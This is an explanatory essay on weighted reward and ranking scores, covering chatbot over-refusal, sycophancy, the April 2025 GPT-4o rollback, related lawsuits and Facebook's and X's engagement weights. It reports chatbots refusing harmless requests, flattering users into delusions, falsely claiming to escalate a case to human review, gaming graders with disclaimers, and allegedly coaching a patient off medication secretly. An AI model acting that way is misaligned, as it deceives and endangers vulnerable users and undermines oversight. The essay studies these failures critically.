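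Li and colleagues measured this problem, known as *over-refusal*, more recently. They trained a conventional reward model on safety comparisons and tested it on two kinds of request. When the chatbot should refuse, the reward model scored the right reply higher 99.3% of the time. When the request was harmless but sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, it did so only 13.6% of the time. A developer who tested it only on dangerous requests would have thought it nearly flawless. Li and colleagues' own weighted rules did much better on the harmless requests, but still scored the wrong reply higher in more than a quarter of cases.

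A chatbot can also gain points by adding a disclaimer if a rule rewards it, and OpenAI lists disclaimers among the things its grader can check for. Under such a rule, a chatbot could congratulate a woman on stopping her medicine and raise its score by adding that it isn't a doctor, without making her any safer. The evidence that warnings protect people is weak. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, a report on recent research, describes a finding that a flattering chatbot can draw even a rational user into a delusional spiral, and that warning the user in advance doesn't prevent it. A perfectly rational user is an idealisation, but some real users also keep perceiving a chatbot as human after being told plainly that it is a machine.

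Giving a crisis number can work in the same way. A reply that gives the number and then returns to the user's plan will pass a rule that checks for the number. The annotators who favoured American hotlines made a similar mistake when they gave credit for a number without asking whether the user could call it. It is harder to establish how often chatbots give a number and then carry on than how often they refuse, but a similar empty gesture is well documented.

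In May 2025 ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT claimed that it was escalating the conversation, and later that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. Neither claim was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT has no such ability. A grader that looked for signs of taking distress seriously would probably have scored these replies well.

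### Safe completions

OpenAI has since changed its safety training in ways that address over-refusal. It trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. With GPT-5 it added *safe completions*, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) presents as a replacement for training a model to either comply or refuse.

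One example is a request for the battery, current and wire needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when it began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". Training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent instead of what its answer would make possible. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for a supplier.

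The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A serious violation has a safety score of zero, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward because it isn't helpful. A model that can't safely answer a question can still get a good reward by offering safer alternatives or supporting the user's wellbeing, which Yuan and colleagues count as indirect helpfulness.

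The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the two scores still lets higher helpfulness offset lower safety unless the safety score is zero. A borderline reply with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 scores 0.54 overall, more than the 0.50 for a fully compliant reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The result also depends on which score is combined with safety. In the two invented conversations used earlier, multiplying engagement by safety would favour the warning with an offer of help for the woman stopping her medication. For the man who has barely slept, it would favour the promise always to be there, which scores 0.40, over telling him to go to bed, which scores 0.08. Using indirect helpfulness instead of engagement could reverse the second result if the grader recognises that he needs sleep.

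In a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in safety training, outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways. Later work in this direction includes *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps a firm boundary on what to refuse and tries to make the refusals more constructive. But the main tests of safe completions covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information, so they provide little evidence about flattery, dependence or delusions.

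### Harm that builds over a conversation

Those harms often develop over many messages. Researchers use the term *affective safety* for the risks that arise when AI systems engage with people's emotions. According to Help Net Security's report, ordinary checks miss these risks because they assess one reply at a time, so they pass a harmful sequence if every reply in it stays below the threshold. The report also cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had come to harm, which found sycophancy in over 70% of messages. Because the analysis covered only people with bad outcomes, it can't show how much sycophancy contributed to the harm or how common it is in conversations that end well.

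Adding up a chatbot's safety scores would reveal some harm that individual scores miss. If a chatbot flatters a user in 300 replies and each scores 0.9 out of 1, no single score is alarming, but the total shortfall is 30 points. That total would be the same whether the chatbot praised 300 different school essays or told someone 300 times that the same theory would save the world. No formula that uses only the individual scores can distinguish these two conversations if those scores are the same, so the replies in each conversation have to be read together.

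The Brooks case complicates this argument, because checks on individual messages did pick up the problem once somebody ran them. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers for studying users' emotional wellbeing. Adler obtained Brooks's transcripts, which ran to over a million words, and applied some of the classifiers to them. According to the news site Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was special. The figures come from one sample of 200 messages, according to the news article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, and OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its product.

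These percentages would mean more with a comparison group. Chatbots often agree with people, so the same classifiers may also flag many conversations in which nothing is wrong. A single flag proves little. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, a harmless conversation with 200 replies has an 87% chance of at least one flag but almost no chance of 170. A company could therefore learn a lot from the share of flagged messages in a conversation, even with fairly crude classifiers, if somebody checked the total and acted on it.

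Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about what he called severe psychological harm. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained again, the team encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic response. A thumbs-down rates a single reply, so it couldn't capture his complaint about a month of conversations.

A more direct approach is to have a judge model read the conversation so far. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, used Claude Opus 4.1 to check each new message, in context, for signs of an unhealthy attachment. This can detect patterns that separate scores miss, but the amount of reading grows quickly. In a conversation with 300 turns of 100 words, a judge that rereads everything at each turn reads about 4.5 million words, 150 times the length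 of the conversation. This monitoring also raises privacy concerns, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions in its account of research on delusional spirals.

Testing with simulated users avoids the privacy problem. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which researchers in New York and London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT responded more safely. Such a test can compare models before release, but real users may behave differently from the simulated one.

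Even a judge that reads everything needs a definition of harm. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent. OpenAI also published figures on how often its models responded well. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that these figures measured compliance with the company's own "desired behavior", and that OpenAI hadn't explained its choice of categories or described its method in much detail. Morrin (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues for benchmarks more closely linked to health outcomes, since the risk develops over time. Researchers would probably have to follow users for weeks or months to establish those links, whereas a grader can score a reply in seconds.

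## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The two main accounts of what happened are the post-mortem that OpenAI published on 2 May and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts mostly agree on the events but differ on how clear a warning the company had.

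### From the A/B test to the rollback

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some of its users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

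HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talks to a new model and judges how it comes across. A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It says it launched the model anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and that this was the wrong decision.

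OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a more worrying exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

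That previous version, GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. The Times reports that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left much of the problem in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only about four days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. We also can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill without a chatbot.

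### The training reward

OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT on reward signals from several sources, which are meant to cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a term to a weighted sum weakens the existing terms in this way, although OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal.

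The Times reported that teams that examined HH after the backlash concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the evidence doesn't show that the thumbs-up signal was the only cause. The update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others.

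An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the old rewards put a flattering reply 0.30 points behind an honest one, and three changes shift the scores in its favor by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Any two changes leave it behind, but all three put it 0.05 ahead. Undoing any one change would fix the problem, so it would have no single cause. OpenAI says it often tests small changes to training separately before combining them into one model. In this example, separate tests would not reveal the problem, and a test of the combined model would reveal it only if it measured flattery.

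The model's instructions may also have contributed to the flattery. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the rollback. In his copy, the earlier instructions told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", while the later ones told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has confirmed that it changed the instructions, but it has not confirmed this wording. If Pliny's copy is accurate, some of the flattery may have come from these instructions rather than the training reward.

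User approval had also shaped GPT-4o long before HH. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2025), describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily on such signals barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

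If this account is right, OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal to a training process that already favoured replies people liked at first sight. That might explain why GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's statements leave the history of the signal slightly unclear. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, whereas the post-mortem describes an additional reward signal based on them. The company may have used the ratings before, but not as a separate reward.

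### The release metric

The A/B test could have shown the effects of the training reward, but it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI says that its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This suggests that a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on the test, whether or not it has become more helpful. Daily return visits, a somewhat different signal, also favoured HH.

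The order of the tests probably made the problem worse. Choosing the most popular of several models that have passed a safety test is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of single replies. If the safety test doesn't measure flattery and the candidates are otherwise about equally good, the most flattering one can win the A/B test.

It is less obvious why users in the test liked HH when the public reaction was so hostile. One explanation is that users may enjoy a single flattering reply but tire of flattery after a week. This fits OpenAI's admission in its first statement that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Another explanation is that the people who complained online were unlike most users. In that case HH's metrics might have stayed good for months, and without the complaints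 the company would have had little reason to withdraw it. OpenAI says it monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, but its post-mortem doesn't give the figures that would help choose between these explanations.

### The missing test

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec told its models not to be sycophantic. Fortune quotes the document as saying that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". According to the Times, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users trying to cause direct harm. The company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but neither kind of check was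 aimed at cases such as ChatGPT praising a user's bad business plan.

OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal record, but they differ on whether the company missed a vague hint, as OpenAI describes, or staff had identified the problem by name before the release.

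A sycophancy test would not necessarily have stopped HH. OpenAI says it had used tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to block a launch. A sycophancy score used in the same way would have given managers one bad number to weigh against the favourable A/B result, for which they had already overruled their own testers. A test that could block the release would have stopped HH despite the flawed training reward. Users would then have kept GG, so the test would also have had to apply to versions already in use.

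### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to train the model more explicitly against sycophancy and to let more users test new versions before release. In the post-mortem three days later, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence came from imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would publish known limitations even for small updates.

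The promise to block releases is the most important of these because it addresses the decision to release HH. OpenAI says it will weigh numbers and testers' impressions together when it approves a model, but it sets no threshold and gives the testers no veto, so a manager who believes the numbers could still overrule them.

OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than immediate approval, but it is still a proxy, since a user may stay satisfied for a long time after a chatbot has gradually convinced him that he is a genius. According to the Journal story, OpenAI later said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the weights.

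### Return visits and the Code Orange memo

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), dated 4 August, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked, and that ChatGPT would now remind people to take breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI also said that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". It argued that its interests matched its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helped would want to keep subscribing.

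HH is a difficult case for this defence. According to the employees, it brought more people back each day, but OpenAI decided it was worse for them. A defender could answer that a short test shows only whether people come back the next day, and that over several months they might tire of a flattering chatbot and leave. That may be true, but HH wasn't available long enough to find out. The earlier study by OpenAI and MIT doesn't settle this either, because its participants chose how much to use ChatGPT.

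In October 2025 OpenAI made the metric a target. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees with access to the message described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

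This doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's August statement that it watched return visits. But Goodhart's law applies once a measure becomes a target. A team can gain daily users without flattery, by making ChatGPT faster or attracting newcomers. It can also gain them by making the chatbot more like HH, and the 5% target counts both kinds of gain equally. The Times doesn't report that the memo changed the training reward.

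A second memo did concern training. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to the Journal story that Low reposted, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings like LM Arena. The reporters write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on the model said that it had given daily use "a 'wow' bump". A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. Those tests mattered more than they had in April, because the company was about to rely again on the signals that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

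### Sycophancy after the update

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In GPT-5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI claimed significant progress in reducing sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. Lower scores are better, and the two GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% below GPT-4o's.

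OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reported that a further update had cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. It also introduced a test for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had been researching in April but had not tested for before release. OpenAI set the criteria itself. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Another early reviewer, thezvi, thought in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that GPT-5's sycophancy still wasn't great.

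Anthropic has reported similar progress. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-check on a personal website, relays the company's claim that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. The two companies used different tests and compared their models with different predecessors, so the percentages don't show whose models flatter less. The percentages are also for 2025 models and may not hold for those in use in late 2026.

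A low score could also become misleading once developers train against the test. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a company might try to teach a model not to be sycophantic and instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A model that has learned to avoid easily spotted flattery, like the praise for the soggy cereal cafe, may still agree too readily with someone's account of a divorce, where a grader has only one side of the story.

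Many users complained that GPT-5's tone was colder and wanted GPT-4o back, so Altman restored it for paying subscribers. One user told him to treat the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o as a measure of success. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, which gives some support to OpenAI's view of return visits, but it doesn't show that the model was good for them.

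### Allegations and findings in court

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. By the following March, it was fighting more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harm, according to *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits Against the AI* (Dupré, 2026). On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Two days later, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that one of them concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide and alleges that ChatGPT is designed to maximise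 engagement.

A lawsuit from the same period resembles the earlier invented medication example. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule to reduce her seizure medicine to nothing over about 25 days and told her not to mention it to her doctor. Their lawyers point out that under the Model Spec, users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. They argue the company could have set the same hard limit for medication. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It contests the allegations and had not yet answered them in court. Wan died more than nine months after the rollback,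 so even if her parents are right about GPT-4o, HH was not the version involved.

Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still undecided in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. Character.AI, a companion app, and its partner Google settled suits over the deaths of two teenagers without admitting liability, so those cases produced no finding about chatbots either. The closest is a California jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, described in The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI*. The jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose mental health had suffered from using Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll and automatic playback had drawn her into compulsive use. Both companies said they would appeal.

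## Weighted scores in social media ranking

Social media companies ranked posts by composite scores long before chatbot companies used such scores in training. A leak and a few voluntary releases revealed some of the weights and, in Facebook's case, what happened when the company changed them.

When someone opens a social media app, a ranking system collects posts she might see. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate, for each post, the probability that she will take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

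score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of a user's feed. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, so the user sees it first, although she is much less likely to like it.

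### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed by what it called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve people's wellbeing by showing them more from friends and family and less passive video. He expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason in internal documents, which they reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

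The documents come from Frances Haugen, a former product manager whose lawyers gave them to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on them, gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

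(The Journal reports 30 points for an RSVP.) A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, so an insult could easily qualify. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's furious comment was still worth 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

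Facebook had a little over a month to choose these point values. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. So the points partly reflected what kept people posting, not only what they found meaningful. The surveys suggested that people cared more about who responded to them than about how, and that many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society objected that Facebook apparently hadn't asked people about the content of the posts or comments.

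An internal company note from November 2019 called the change "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as predicted, while Metz reports that time spent looking at the News Feed increased. Posts from close friends were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

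In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One BuzzFeed article about things white people are guilty of saying had 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links from BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they had more negative comments.

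Political parties also responded to the new weights. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party running a negative campaign has reason to blame an algorithm. The Journal also cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which would probably have made people angrier under any ranking system.

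### The angry emoji

A reaction emoji counted as much as five likes because it took slightly more effort and suggested a stronger feeling. Love and anger reactions had the same weight. Before launch, one employee asked whether this would fill feeds with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation of the documents. By 2019, the company's data scientists had found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

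Zuckerberg had suggested the angry face as a way to show dislike, but the weight also applied when people used it that way, so their reactions counted as a signal to show more such posts. A positive weight on an ambiguous action has this effect whatever the user's reason for taking it. The "haha" emoji was also ambiguous in Myanmar, where, according to an internal note, people took it as an insult on posts that weren't jokes.

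Facebook reduced the angry emoji to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced that the emoji would count for nothing from about October. A planning document from July shows that staff had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. At the same time, Facebook planned to change the weights of other reaction emojis and to stop counting some bad interactions, such as deleted comments and single-character comments.

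According to the Post's account of the documents, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their level of activity didn't change. This is useful evidence because the company looked at both harmful content and activity, the two sides of the supposed trade-off. But it had planned the other changes for the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the change to the angry emoji alone. That emoji had also already lost most of its points, so the result doesn't show that activity held steady after the earlier cuts, or that it would have if the company had cut the points for comments.

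### Fixes that failed or stalled

Facebook also tried to push individual posts down the feed. Its systems could halve the score of a post they classified as bad. That was enough for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even when halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving is a weak penalty when scores have no upper limit. If an ordinary post scores 1,000, a post that scores a billion would need about twenty halvings to fall below it.

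Another proposed fix was to reduce the influence of *downstream MSI*, a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, doing this for political and health posts lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said the company wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

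That condition made the fix very hard to approve, because the company was judging a correction to MSI by its effect on MSI. Downstream MSI existed to find posts that would draw comments and shares, so removing it would almost certainly reduce the comments and shares that MSI counts.

Restricting the fix to certain subjects also had a practical weakness, because the classifier that recognised political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The missed posts kept their boost, however false they were. In a planning document on those countries, Facebook staff therefore proposed testing the removal of this component for all content.

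Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some of those divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, told the Journal that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions beforehand. Another spokesperson said that Facebook was working to reduce the distribution of content that created negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

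In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff objects to how reporters used the documents, saying that many are casual posts by employees who had no part in the decisions, and that redacted names make it hard to tell which ones to trust. That is a good reason to discount personal comments, such as the one about a polarised mother. It applies less to the point values, the surveys and the tests of changed weights, which came from people whose job was to study the ranking.

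### Twitter's published weights

Twitter's formula also gave points for replies, but it took points away for signs that a user didn't want a post. The company released part of its ranking code in 2023, along with weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.005 for watching half of a video and 75 for replying and getting a response from the author. Negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had a weight of −369. The third-party site *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

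Accounts of the reply weight differ. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet. A weight of 13.5 would make a reply worth 27 likes, so the centre may have confused likes with retweets, or Twitter may have changed the number. The centre also noted that the release left out the trained models and the data, so outsiders could see how Twitter combined its predictions but could not make the predictions.

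A weight of −369 seems large enough to make any post that people are likely to report rank very low. The table compares two posts using the published weights and invented probabilities. One is a photo of a garden, and the other is a sneering remark about people from a certain town, by an author who enjoys arguing with everyone who objects.

| Predicted action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: points | Sneer: probability | Sneer: points |
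|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.14 | 20% | 2.70 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 6% | 4.50 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.07 | 2% | −1.48 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.04 | 1% | −3.69 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | | 2.06 |

The user is a hundred times as likely to report the sneering post as the garden post, yet the sneering post scores about four times as much. It would stay ahead until the chance of a report reached about 1.4%. Reports are rare even on unpleasant posts, since most people who dislike a post just scroll past, so the large weight on reports multiplies a very small probability. As in any weighted sum, the weights also determine how much of one term offsets another. A reply that the author engages with counts under both reply terms, for 88.5 points, so a little over four such replies offset one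 report.

If the man who posted the sneer never answered anyone, it would score about −2.4, well below the garden post. He can therefore raise its score without improving the remark, by arguing with his critics often enough that the model learns to predict his replies.

The probabilities also differ by user. Suppose a user who already despises that town has only a 0.1% chance of giving negative feedback and a 0.01% chance of reporting. With the other numbers unchanged, the sneering post scores 7.1 for him. The people it insults may be very likely to report it, but that mostly lowers its score in their own feeds, unless the model also uses their reports to make predictions for others. Reports are a better measure of whether a particular user wants the post than of whether the post does harm.

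The negative terms are still an improvement on Facebook's original points, under which an angry reaction could only raise a post's ranking. The large weight on negative feedback is good because it lets people improve their feeds by clicking "not interested", according to an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The analysis also describes the apparent absence of predictions about *dwell* (how long somebody pauses on a post) as a good thing. People often pause on things they would never share or recommend.

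### What X has published since

Twitter, now called X, has since moved its ranking towards dwell time. Social Media Today reviewed a later version of X's documentation and found that the main factors were much the same as before, with the largest weight, 75, still given to a reply that the post's author engages with. In January 2026, X released new code and said it would update it every four weeks (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The code gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and "not interested" clicks.

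The online guide *X Algorithm Playbook* reproduces the code that adds up the score. That code has terms for likes, replies and reposts, negative terms for blocks, mutes and reports, and two terms for dwelling on a post. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds a user will spend looking at a post. If these accounts are right, X has added the kind of signal whose absence the Knight analysis described as a good thing.

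The names of the terms are better established than their weights. The playbook suggests that a report counts about twenty times as much as an ordinary action, and a block about ten times, but it marks both figures as approximate. They may be guesses, so they are too uncertain to use in a calculation like the one above. Meta also publishes descriptions of its ranking. *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated in June 2026) says that Meta's models and their inputs change frequently.

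Publishing a formula lets outsiders criticise it, but it also lets people aim for what it rewards. PiunikaWeb followed its account of X's new code with tips for getting more reach: leaving hooks that make people want to reply, asking questions without spelling out the answer, and being slightly contrarian. Some of this advice may lead to better conversations, but an author can follow all of it without having anything more interesting to say. As more authors do so, replies become a less reliable sign of a post's quality.

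### An audit against a chronological feed

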